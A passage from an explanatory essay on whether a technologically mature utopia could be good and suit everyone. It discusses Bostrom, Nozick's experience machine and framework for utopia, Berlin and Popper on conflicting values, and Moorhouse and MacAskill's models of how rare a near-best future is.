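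The difference seems to be that the couple want their friend's own words for reasons that have nothing to do with keeping the friend busy. Many traditions and some religious duties also require people to act for themselves. A robot can't fast for someone on Yom Kippur, for example. Bostrom suspects that there are many such "quiet values", which urgent needs now obscure. But people in a plastic world could edit the wish for a friend's own words out of their minds, so this source of purpose would last only as long as they chose to keep wanting things from each other.

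The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom accepts that redundant people would fail that test, but asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good, which utopians could do better than we can. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals or explain how to weigh one good against another. Without such weights, nobody can tell whether rich experience makes up for a shortage of meaning.

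This gap is serious if we are asking whether life in deep utopia would be excellent, but it matters less if we are asking whether it would be far better than life in any society so far. Bostrom thinks that removing everything that now makes human and animal lives miserable might be reason enough by itself to want deep utopia, though he mostly sets this point aside. A parent whose child has leukaemia would probably accept some loss of purpose in exchange for a cure.

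### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, introduced in 1974, is the best-known argument against settling for pleasure and texture. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which a machine can give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. You would plug in for life and forget that you had done so. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in.

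Most people say they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine. According to the New Statesman (2025), Nozick's explanation is that we want to be kind and generous people, not merely to have the experience of being so. Philosophers long treated this refusal as a conclusive argument against the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes. They inferred that most people care about reality for its own sake, and that the best explanation of this is that reality is valuable for its own sake. Later experiments cast doubt on the first of these claims.

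In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports that 66 of 79 first-year students preferred reality when given Nozick's scenario. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as the worry that it might malfunction.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student in philosophy, had already reversed the question. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes his scenario, in which a stranger comes to your door and apologises because, by mistake, your whole life has been a computer program. Would you like to be unplugged? If people simply valued reality, they should say yes. Many said no, which De Brigard attributed to status quo bias, an unjustified preference for keeping things as they are.

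Weijers then tried to remove the bias. In one version, the reader advises a stranger called Boris on whether to enter the machine. In another, Boris has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, so neither choice is the status quo.

| Scenario | Where the person starts | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's, as tested by Weijers | Reality | About 16% |
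| De Brigard: life outside is worse | Machine | 21 of 24 people |
| De Brigard: life outside is neither better nor worse, but quite different | Machine | 59% |
| Weijers: advice to Boris | Reality | 48% |
| Weijers: advice to Boris after half a life in each | Both | 60% |

The row with 21 of 24 proves little by itself, since the life outside was a prison sentence and anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to that. Weijers also warns that his students and De Brigard's were different groups, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the status quo. The difference between his two Boris scenarios just missed statistical significance. The clearer finding is that the large majority for reality disappears when the question changes. Weijers concludes that his least biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

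The philosopher Basil Smith argued, as *Experience machine experiments* reports, that people stay put because they want to keep their existing relationships, which may be a rational preference rather than a bias. De Brigard's subjects would have lost everyone they knew by unplugging. If Smith is right, the experiments support Bostrom's last reply, because people in both situations are holding on to particular people. De Brigard hasn't changed his mind, and in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025) he adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning and fulfilment there.

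The experience machine can still be used to test Bostrom's replies, whatever it proves about wellbeing in general. Pleasure and texture would be just as available inside it. Someone in the machine would only seem to climb Everest, so whether they have artificial purpose depends on whether seeming to climb counts. The wedding speech example fails completely if the bride and groom aren't conscious. Greenberg similarly says that talking to AI companions would lose much of its point if they weren't conscious. Bostrom thinks people might stop worrying about this after a while, but he doesn't claim that they should.

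Alexander doubts that sport and religion would survive, and wonders whether bored utopians might turn to something like Nozick's experience machine. They could erase their memories and spend a century as Napoleon, and their struggles would feel entirely real. But anyone who accepts this as a cure for purposelessness accepts that feeling needed is enough, which Nozick's readers thought they were denying when they refused to enter the machine.

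### Why descriptions of utopia disappoint

In a Christmas 1943 essay for the magazine *Tribune*, George Orwell argued that writers had failed at every attempt to describe permanent happiness. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* seem happy, he argued, because their Christmas dinner comes only once a year. Bostrom has noticed the same problem and compares utopia-building to plastic surgery. Removing one wart improves a face, but if you keep improving it, you end up with something nobody wants to look at.

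It is hard to say how much this proves. Orwell might be right that happiness needs contrast, in which case a permanently happy society is incoherent and no technology could produce it. Or the problem might lie with readers, whose hopes and projects all belong to their present lives, so any very different life seems like somebody else's. Alexander regrets that none of the stories in *Deep Utopia* is set in a utopia, and he isn't sure he could write one himself. He considers whether such a story can be written a fair test of Bostrom's vision. But stories need trouble in a way that lives don't, so a long, contented marriage can be excellent for the couple even if it would make a hopeless plot.

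The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks our failure to imagine a perfect society is weak evidence about how good one could be. He distinguishes concrete utopias from sublime ones. A concrete utopia describes particular arrangements, such as shared property or unlimited pizza, and is usually much too small and familiar. He illustrates this with Bostrom's image of apes who consider becoming human and list plenty of bananas among the advantages. A sublime utopia avoids that problem by stressing how far the good future lies beyond our understanding, but it can become so vague that nobody could want it.

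Carlsmith takes a position between them, starting from the best moments of actual lives. Those moments prove that life can be at least that good, if only briefly. They happen in brains, small organs that run on about 20 watts, and modest changes in brain chemistry already make an enormous difference to how life feels. He infers that other physical systems could go much further in whatever direction makes the best moments good.

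This is a good argument that better experiences are physically possible. It is a weaker argument that people would value them so much more, and Carlsmith says this is where he is most likely to be wrong, because our values might be too small for what is available. The argument also tells us less about whole lives than about moments, since a week of rapture might wear a person out. Technology that could edit minds might prevent this, but the argument would then depend on that technology. Carlsmith says humanity could build such a world with enough patience and wisdom, but he offers no plan for getting there. He thinks people should protect the possibility and leave the design to a wiser and safer civilisation, partly because movements that believed they were building paradise have often been willing to kill for it.

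### Whether human beings would still be at the centre

Several reviewers think Bostrom focuses on the wrong beings. Davis finds it odd that he never explores how nonhuman beings would fare at technological maturity. She considers a solved universe run by *Homo sapiens* with its old desires a fantasy. She argues that people who could change themselves would do so, and that a plastic world would mostly contain minds that were no longer human or had never been biological.

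In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson is more interested in what vastly more capable beings would do than in what someone like himself would do among them. He thinks people like us are unlikely to stay rich, peaceful and in control for long. Even if they did, he doubts they would share Bostrom's values, which he considers typical of left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. Many people in the past would have asked about honour, conquest or the number of their descendants, which Bostrom says little about.

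Bostrom can fairly reply that people now alive may have to make decisions about such a future, and must use the values they have to think about it. He also says elsewhere that the future should go well for animals and digital minds. But Hanson's objection is harder to answer if people can edit their own minds. They could learn to love almost any world, as Peer loves his table legs, so their approval afterwards would be poor evidence that the world is good. Someone would have to judge the change before making it, using values that came from one culture at one time.

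## Arguments over whether one society can suit everyone

Anyone who judges a possible utopia in advance also judges it for other people, who may want something different. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1969) argued that no amount of knowledge or goodwill would remove this difficulty. He attacked the old belief that all genuine values must ultimately be compatible, and blamed it more than any other belief for killings in the name of justice, progress or the happiness of future generations.

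Berlin once broadly shared the belief that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that the true answers are all compatible. In an address printed in The New York Review of Books in 1988, he describes finding these assumptions in thinkers from Plato to Condorcet. Machiavelli made him doubt the last one. Machiavelli thought that a republic like ancient Rome needs proud, bold citizens who will use power, while a Christian life calls for humility and the acceptance of suffering. He condemned neither ideal, but he thought nobody could combine them.

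Berlin came to see such conflicts everywhere. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak unprotected. An artist may produce a masterpiece by neglecting his family. A judge who gives a thief the full sentence she deserves can't also show her mercy. Berlin thought that both sides have real value in each case, and that choosing one means losing some of the other.

Berlin denied that this was relativism, which he compared to one person preferring coffee and another champagne. He argued that people can understand why others live for values they don't share, and that the ends a human being could intelligibly pursue are limited in number. Greater intelligence wouldn't resolve conflicts between these values. When people agree on ends, Berlin wrote, the remaining questions are technical, and experts or machines can settle them. A superintelligent machine could tell the judge exactly how each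 sentence would affect the thief, her victims and the crime rate, but the judge would still have to choose.

MacCallum (1967), in *Berlin on the Compatibility of Values, Ideals, and "Ends"*, separates Berlin's charge that the belief in compatible values is false from his charge that it does harm. Berlin thinks the belief is false on conceptual grounds, because in a world where justice and mercy never conflicted, the words would no longer mean what we mean by them. If he is right, no society can fully realise every value, but one could still be far better than any so far. Berlin accepted that people can cure some ills, including hunger and slavery. He wanted them to prevent extreme suffering first and to settle the rest by compromises that would always need repair.

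### How much of the conflict abundance would remove

A critic writing in First Things (*The One and the Many*) points out that Berlin occasionally calls the perfect society incoherent only "in terrestrial terms", though he usually writes as if it would be incoherent in heaven too. The qualification matters if machines could greatly change conditions on earth.

Imagine an island with 100 families, each of which wants ten hectares of land. The island has only 600 hectares to share, so they quarrel. If machines grew the food in towers and built new ground out to sea, there could be 1,000 hectares and most of the quarrel would end. (Two families might still want the same hillside because both have grandparents buried there.)

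Suppose each family also wants to be among the ten most admired on the island. Only ten of the hundred families can succeed, however rich the island becomes. The islanders can reduce the disappointment by admiring more things, so that one family is known for its roses and another for its chess, but that won't satisfy a family that wants to come top overall.

Abundance can make it cheaper for groups that want different public cultures to live in separate towns, but it can't give one town both cultures. Imagine an island town where sixty families want a weekly day of rest with no shops or music, and forty want a market on that day. Soundproof walls don't help, because the sixty want a quiet that everyone shares. With plenty of land, the forty could found their own town, but families who want the whole island to keep the day of rest would still be unhappy.

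Abundance would similarly ease some of the conflicts in Berlin's own examples and leave others. Feeding the hungry would restrict other people's liberty less if food cost almost nothing. The artist's family could live in comfort but would still miss his company, and the judge would still have to choose between justice and mercy. Berlin also thought that every solved problem creates unforeseen needs, so abundance would probably bring some new conflicts.

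### Planning a whole society towards an ideal

Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the course of history, also argued that nobody should try to rebuild a society to match a fixed ideal. His case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) is more practical than Berlin's. Planners must first decide what the finished society will look like. No experiment can settle that, so they have to persuade or overpower everyone who prefers a different ideal. The work requires strong central power and disrupts many people's lives. Planners who stopped for every complaint would never finish, so they learn to ignore complaints, including those from which they could have learned that the plan was failing. Because they change so much at once, they can't tell which change did the damage. The work also takes so long that their successors may no longer want the ideal for which people made sacrifices.

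Popper's alternative was "piecemeal engineering". Reformers should find the most urgent evils, try to remove them one at a time and watch what happens.

Berlin adds that if a plan would make humanity happy forever, almost any sacrifice seems justified, and anyone who objects looks merely ignorant. The revolutions he had in mind support both arguments about how such projects tend to go wrong. But the arguments don't prove that every attempt must end in coercion, since a few hundred volunteers can found a commune on a fixed plan and leave if it disappoints them.

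The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a related charge against the AI industry in 2024. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, introduces their paper on a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which mocks chief executives who promise that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will bring utopia "any day now". "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability.

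An idea's origins are poor evidence of whether it is right. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* also objects that the label lumps varied ideas together and blames everyone who holds any of them for the worst beliefs of some. But the claim about power doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, because any company that expects its product to bring utopia has a ready excuse for harms it causes on the way. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, which is close to what Popper recommended for social reform.

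Defenders of progress can reply that these arguments apply to blueprints for an ideal society but not to open-ended improvement. People don't have to agree on an ideal society to want a cure for malaria, the kind of benefit Amodei is most confident about. Popper himself allowed that a piecemeal reformer might privately hope for an ideal state one day. The reply answers his objection to fixed ideals, but he was equally worried about changing so much at once that nobody can learn from the mistakes. Very fast AI progress could do that even without a blueprint.

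### Nozick's choice of worlds

Robert Nozick thought a utopia didn't need a single blueprint for everyone. In Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks you to suppose that you can create any world by imagining it, including its inhabitants. They have the same power, so any of them can leave for a world they would rather live in, whose inhabitants can leave too. He calls a world an "association" if everyone is free to leave it, and an "east-berlin" if some of its inhabitants are not. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another that they would prefer and that they think would last.

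You can't set yourself up as a tyrant in a stable association, because your subjects would leave for the same world without you. Nozick generalises this into a condition:

*If A is a stable association, no smaller group S within A exists whose members would all be better off in an association of their own.*

This resembles what economists call the core. Suppose three people together produce goods worth 12, and two of them could produce 10 without the third. If the third person takes 4, the other two share 8 and would do better to leave. The third can therefore take at most 2, which is the amount they add. Nozick argues that associations would also bid against each other for members, so people would receive no less than they add, unless all the members of an association accept some other rule, such as equal shares.

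He doesn't prove that any stable association exists, and he gives an example in which none would. If *n* people always produce *n*² and share it equally, each gets *n*. People in a group of ten get 10 each but would get 20 each in a group of twenty, so everyone keeps leaving for a bigger group.

Nozick uses the model to argue that people's best worlds differ. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses, Frank Sinatra and dozens of others, ending with you and your parents, and asks you to describe the one society that would be best for all of them. He asks whether it would be luxurious or austere, and whether it would have marriage, religion or danger. Even people who share values may weigh them differently, so no single compromise will suit everyone.

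Nozick has a separate argument for anyone who still thinks one society would be best for all. He says nobody could design it just by thinking, any more than a group of cavemen could have designed the best society for all time. It would be better to let people try many communities and abandon the bad ones, a process he calls filtering. The real-world version of his model is therefore a "framework" within which people found, join and leave communities, and nobody may force a community on anyone else. In his preface, Nozick equates this framework with the minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud.

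This is an ingenious answer to Berlin and Popper. People who want incompatible things can live in different places, and a failed experiment hurts mainly those who chose it. But the answer depends on people being able to leave.

### Exit costs, children and harm to others

Unlike moving between imaginary worlds, moving between real communities can mean losing savings, friends and language. In *The framework for utopia*, the philosopher Ralf Bader points out that people may therefore stay in a mediocre community because they would lose too much by leaving. Their staying is evidence that the community suits them only if they could leave freely and without losing anything.

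Nozick's account of voluntary choice makes this problem worse, because he holds that a worker whose only alternative is starvation still chooses the job voluntarily, provided that everyone else acted within their rights. By the same reasoning, a woman who can't afford to leave her village stays there voluntarily. Abundance could help her a great deal, since machines might make transport, housing and retraining almost free, but she would still have to leave her mother behind if her mother wanted to stay.

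Children don't choose their community. Suppose a religious village teaches girls that the outside world is wicked and gives them no other education. At eighteen they may leave, but they know little about where they could go and may not want to find out. Nozick recognises that communities might keep members ignorant to stop them leaving, and that someone would have to enforce freedom of movement. The framework could require schools to teach children about other ways of life, but that would override parents who think innocence of the world is part of a good upbringing. Without such a requirement, the right to leave would be of little use to their daughters.

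People also care about how outsiders live. Nozick calls those who would use force to spread their way of life "imperialists". Bader explains that the framework lets them run their own community as they like but bars them from conquering others. They will never be fully content, and neither will a peaceful vegetarian who wants nobody anywhere to eat meat. Preferences about other people's lives can't all be satisfied together, so Bader limits the claim to people's preferences about their own community. With that limit, Nozick's framework could in principle suit everyone, but only in a narrower sense than "utopia" suggests.

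A village that experiments with dangerous viruses endangers its neighbours even if they stay away, so someone needs the power to inspect its laboratory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later wrote that a society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, meaning rights against interference. An attack would violate these rights, but it is less clear at what point imposing a risk on others would. The more dangerous technology becomes, the more supervision the framework would require.

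Some beings could not leave a society even if its rules allowed it. Nozick's model covers only those with the full rights of human beings, which leaves out farm animals. A digital mind running on someone else's computer couldn't leave without the help of the computer's owner. Nozick had to add a rule to his thought experiment that forbids people from imagining inhabitants whose greatest wish is to be slaves, because such inhabitants would make a miserable world stable. If engineers learn to build minds with chosen desires, someone will have to pass and enforce an actual law, and people would first have to agree on which minds it protects.

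### Whether redesigned minds would still quarrel

Brian Tomasik (2017), who writes about reducing suffering, doubts that technology could remove the conflict by changing people. He thinks an outcome that deserves to be called utopia is improbable even if human values keep control of the far future, though he admits that this depends on the definition and that he hasn't studied the question in depth.

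He points out that middle-class people in rich countries already have enough to eat and still bully one another, get jealous and take offence. He grants that engineers might edit minds to suffer much less, but expects disagreements to remain over whether people should be free to do evil, whether nature lovers should be allowed to run simulations in which animals feel themselves being eaten, and whether a civilisation should fix its values permanently or let them drift.

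Scarcity might also return. Some people want only a comfortable life, but a utilitarian who values pleasure might want to turn as much matter as possible into happy computations, and an egoist might want endless copies of himself. The people who wanted the most would tend to take the most resources and multiply until resources ran short again. A central authority could stop them, but some people would regard that authority as dystopian.

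Tomasik mainly argues that nothing so far has lived up to its ideal. Democracy didn't end the influence of money, and the internet spread malware along with knowledge. These examples are good evidence against expecting a society without serious faults, but weaker evidence against expecting one far better than any before, because the industrial revolution brought the kind of jump in well-being that Muehlhauser charted.

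Editing everyone to want the same things would end the quarrels, but someone would first have to choose those wants, and people who disagreed would have good reason to fight over the choice. Berlin thought that people in a society with only technical problems left would have stopped using their moral and spiritual imagination. Tomasik considers a compromise among all of humanity the best hope, but he expects whoever holds power when advanced AI arrives to dominate it.

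### Aiming for a good position instead of a final state

Such a bargain might be easier to reach if everyone stood to gain enormously. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, bases a proposal on this idea in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopian" outcomes are futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off. Rivals only have to prefer such a future to the present, even if they disagree about what a good society is.

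Drexler argues that a thousandfold growth in resources would make greed less tempting. Suppose two rivals each hold half of all resources, and the total is about to grow. They can split the new total equally, or one can try to take 90% of it. If the attempt fails, that rival keeps only what it has now. The table shows the highest risk of failure at which the attempt would still be worthwhile, calculated here to illustrate Drexler's argument.

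| How the rival values resources | Total grows by half | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is worth the same | 59% | 8% |
| Each extra unit is worth the same | 71% | 44% |

Suppose two rivals are equally rich and each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. If they share a thousandfold expansion equally, each gains ln(1,000) ≈ 6.91 units of value. A rival who takes 90% gains ln(1,800) ≈ 7.50, so trying to take that much is worthwhile only if the risk of failing and gaining nothing is below 1 − 6.91/7.50, or about 8%. Even a rival left with the remaining 10% would be 200 times richer than before.

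The bottom row describes someone like Tomasik's utilitarian, for whom twice the matter means twice the happiness. Growth makes that person less tempted by conflict, but a 44% risk is still a lot to accept. Drexler also concedes that the argument works best if people see the expansion as one huge step from where they are now. If it comes in many smaller steps, each offers a new opportunity to grab more. He thinks growth can ease competition for status only to some degree, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem. So his proposal avoids much of the disagreement about ends among people who mainly want more for themselves, but not among people who want to rule or convert their neighbours.

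MacAskill proposes preparing for a choice that people aren't yet ready to make. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses "viatopia" for a halfway stage at which society is heading for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He rejects utopian planning because past generations were confident about ideals that now look dystopian, and he expects our descendants to feel the same about ours. But he also thinks Popper's method of solving the most urgent problem first is inadequate for the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once. The method doesn't settle whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

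He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that an education will keep her options open. He provisionally lists things that would help a society whatever its goals, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions for choosing well, such as debates in which better arguments tend to win and time to reflect on values.

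Most of the list would appeal to people with very different ideals, but it isn't neutral. A monastic community may see abundance as a temptation, and believers who think God has already revealed the truth may see no need to reconsider their values. Someone also has to decide which arguments count as better. MacAskill wants to keep many futures possible, but he also wants viatopian institutions to be hard to overturn, which is a mild form of lock-in. Even the teenager who stays at school gives something up if she turns out to want a career as a gymnast.

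Viatopia therefore postpones much of the conflict over ends, though the delay may still be worthwhile. People who no longer fear war or hunger could find it easier to compromise, and some of their disagreements might turn out to be about facts. But if Berlin is right that some ends clash whatever people learn, reflection alone won't lead everyone to agree on which ends to pursue. A near-best future would then depend on people's values converging anyway, or on those who still disagreed being able to trade.

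## Models of how rare a near-best future is

How much people would have to agree, or trade, to reach a near-best future depends on how many different futures would be near-best. If almost any rich and peaceful society came close to the best one possible, people could disagree about a great deal and still get there. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that very few societies would. They compare a near-best future to an uninhabited island, which a ship might reach because the island is large, because the crew steer well, or because the ship can send out several boats. The paper focuses on the island's size, which represents how many futures are near-best.

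### Scoring futures with gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill need a way to say that one future is, for instance, half as good as another. They give a score of 0 to extinction with no worthwhile successor. They give a score of 1 to a "best feasible future", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. To score any other future, you compare it with a gamble between these two. Suppose some future seems exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best feasible future with a 30% chance of extinction. It then scores 0.7:

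0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The 90% line for eutopia is therefore 0.9 on this scale, and a future that scores above 0.5 counts as "mostly-great". Crossing either line adds no extra value, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth as much as a rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

This scale implies some alarming comparisons. If a wonderful future scores below 0.5, then a 60% chance of eutopia with a 40% chance of extinction is better, because 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Many people would refuse that gamble, some because they think it wrong to risk everyone's lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, and say that you can think the gamble has better prospects and still think it would be wrong to choose it.

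Other people would refuse because they think the wonderful future is nearly as good as anything could be. They would score it close to 1, so they can accept the scale and reject only the claim that eutopia is hard to reach. More seriously, the arithmetic works only for people who can rank any two prospects and whose rankings are consistent. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave everyone else out of the analysis and concede that most people today probably don't have such rankings.

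### What a wonderful world might be missing

To test whether abundance and freedom would be enough for a near-best future, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live in it at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They bargain instead of fighting wars, science advances safely, nature recovers, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this future could still miss most of the value that was achievable, even though it is hard to see what anyone could complain about.

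The most obvious reason a happy future could fall far short of the best one is its size. A hundred billion people could live in one solar system, but a galaxy full of equally happy people could contain billions of times as much happiness. Whether that matters depends on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. For example, one world might have 100 people with a wellbeing of 10 each, and another might have 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 2 each. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, so the larger world is better, with 2,000 to the smaller world's 1,000. A critical-level view subtracts a threshold from each person's wellbeing before adding. If the threshold is 3, the smaller world scores 700 and the larger one scores −1,000. A society that settled on the wrong theory could therefore make a huge mistake without making anyone unhappy.

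Digital minds raise a similar problem. If people own them, as they now own software, vast numbers of minds might have much worse lives than they could have had, even if none of them suffered. If digital minds can vote, they might soon outnumber human voters and run society. Anyone who thinks human values matter most would see that as a disaster.

People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Today the main theories mostly give the same practical advice, since health and money help with nearly everything. But with mature technology, people could fill the future with machines that feel constant bliss but know nothing and love nobody. That future could be close to ideal or a waste of nearly everything, depending on whether only experiences matter, which is the question behind Nozick's experience machine.

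Someone also has to divide up space. If whoever arrives first keeps what they find, a few people might own most of the stars. Equal shares would prevent this, but some owners would waste theirs. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the universe alone, which would be a terrible loss to anyone who prefers a planet full of good lives to a lifeless one. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that there is often no safe choice that every reasonable person would consider good, though they don't claim to know who is right on these questions.

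Moorhouse and MacAskill support this with history. Since the start of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, which even the victims often didn't see as wrong. Many people with otherwise opposed views also think the present is a moral catastrophe, whether because of abortion, preventable child deaths or the destruction of nature. Moorhouse and MacAskill point to the tens of billions of animals that live in misery on farms each year.

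This is good evidence that people overlook serious wrongs. It is weaker evidence that a common-sense utopia would lose most of its value, because leaving a galaxy empty, unlike slavery, has no victims. Someone who cares only about the people and animals that exist won't count the empty galaxy as a loss.

Common-sense utopia would also be far better than any society so far, however far it fell short of the best feasible future. In 2026, Moorhouse answered readers' questions about Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. He warned that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value can sound barren, though it wouldn't be. Its joy and freedom would be real, and could dwarf all the good that people have enjoyed until now. So utopia in the ordinary sense might be common even if he and MacAskill are right that eutopia is rare.

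### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could ruin much of a future's value, because that value is more like a product of several factors than a sum. A world of happy, free people who are all clones of each other might be far from ideal if diversity matters. In one of their examples, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on five factors and 0.03 on a sixth. The average is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02. They think the same can be true of individual lives. Someone with good friends, a good job and severe chronic pain may have a life that is closer to average than to excellent.

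In the simplest model, each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. With five factors multiplied together, the mean value of the future is (½)⁵, or about 0.03, even though the average factor is 0.5. A future at the 75th centile, better than three quarters of possible futures, has a value of 0.034. One at the 99.9th centile has a value of about 0.48.

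The share of futures above any given score, *v*, comes from taking logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The negative logarithm of each factor follows an exponential distribution, and the sum of five of them follows a gamma distribution. With *x* = −ln *v*, this gives:

share above *v* = 1 − *v*(1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6 + *x*⁴/24)

If *v* is 0.5, *x* is 0.693 and the bracket comes to 1.9985. The share is then 1 − 0.99925, or about 0.08%. But even very lucky futures in this model fall well short of 1, so 0.5 is too strict a line. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a mostly-great future as one with at least half the value of the 99.99th centile, which is 0.641 in the model. Half of that is about 0.321, and about 0.6% of futures score higher, or one in 160. Eutopia requires 90% of 0.641, which about one future in 3,800 achieves. (When they present the model, they call the 99.9th centile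 "best feasible" instead. That would raise the share of mostly-great futures to about 1.6%.)

The table applies the 99.99th-centile benchmark to other versions of the model. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't give these shares, but they follow from the same kind of arithmetic.

| Version of the model | Mean value | 99.99th centile | Share that is mostly-great |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
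| Two factors | 0.25 | 0.99 | 16% |
| Three factors | 0.13 | 0.92 | 4% |
| Five factors | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.6% |
| Ten factors | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.08% |
| Five factors that always equal each other | 0.17 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Five factors, each from 0.5 to 1 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 8% |
| Five factors, each from 0.8 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 95% |
| Five factors from 0 to 1, averaged instead of multiplied | 0.50 | 0.92 | 62% |

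Depending on its assumptions, the model makes mostly-great futures either very rare or almost certain. Nobody has measured how many factors there are or how widely they vary. Even the count is partly subjective, because splitting "happiness" into "pleasure" and "freedom from pain" would make the same world look less likely to turn out well. The model shows how a future that is good in most ways could still be far from the best, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

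The assumption of independence also seems doubtful, since a society that reasons carefully about digital minds would probably reason carefully about space as well. MacAskill and Philip Trammell assume a similar correlation in a supplement to the essays, where they expect a world that nearly destroys itself to be badly run in other ways. The row in which all five factors are equal is an extreme case of such correlation. It raises the share of mostly-great futures about twentyfold, but only to 13%, so correlation alone doesn't make eutopia easy.

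A more basic problem is that the factors are all positive, so no future in the model can be worse than extinction. If one of the five could fall anywhere from −1 to 1, half of all futures would be worse than extinction and the mean would be 0. Two such factors would produce nonsense, because two negatives multiply to a positive and a society that was terrible in both ways would score well. Moorhouse said in 2026 that he and MacAskill had left out bad futures to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't think such futures were very unlikely or safe to ignore. This is reasonable in an essay about improving good futures, but it makes the model too optimistic as a description of everything that might happen.

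### Fussy and easygoing views

The product is only an illustration, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also go through the moral views someone might use to score futures. They call a view "fussy" if, by its standards, few futures would be mostly-great without more effort than people make today to bring about the best outcomes. Their rough threshold is a chance below 1% of a mostly-great future. On an "easygoing" view, many more futures would qualify.

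The total view is a good example of a fussy view. It puts no upper limit on value, and twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would score one 20-billionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that the best use of matter is far better than almost any other, so filling the other galaxies wouldn't be enough on its own. They cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They admit that Russell was probably exaggerating. The survey is also weak evidence about minds that nobody has built yet.

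Anyone who accepts the total view has to prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This seems absurd to many people, and one way to avoid the conclusion is to hold that value has an upper limit.

How fussy the view is depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, and there are a vast number of alien civilisations, then humanity can add only a small fraction of the total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so value would still rise roughly in proportion to resources, and the view would be as fussy as before. If the limit instead applies to the difference humanity makes, it matters whether someone scores good and bad things separately or subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit.

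Suppose, for illustration, that *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), which approaches 1 as *x* grows, and that *x* units of bad are worth −*x*/(*x* + 1). One society produces 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another produces 5 units of good and none of bad.

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Score goods and bads separately, then add | 10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 0.41 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |
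| Subtract bads from goods, then score | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 ≈ 0.83 |

When good and bad are scored separately, a tiny amount of bad can rule out a mostly-great future. Suppose one star system's worth of good is enough to get halfway to the upper limit, and the same amount of bad gets halfway to the lower one. A civilisation spread over 10²² stars would then fail to be mostly-great if it put one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use, however well it used the rest. The same share of the world's present wealth of about $400 trillion is about four millionths of a cent.

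Subtracting first does give an easygoing view, but that view has strange results of its own. It would count a future as mostly-great if it contained a million galaxies of misery, just enough happiness elsewhere to cancel that misery out, and a single common-sense utopia around one star. If there is no limit on how bad things can get, the view may also favour extinction, because a small chance of an enormous disaster would outweigh a large chance of eutopia.

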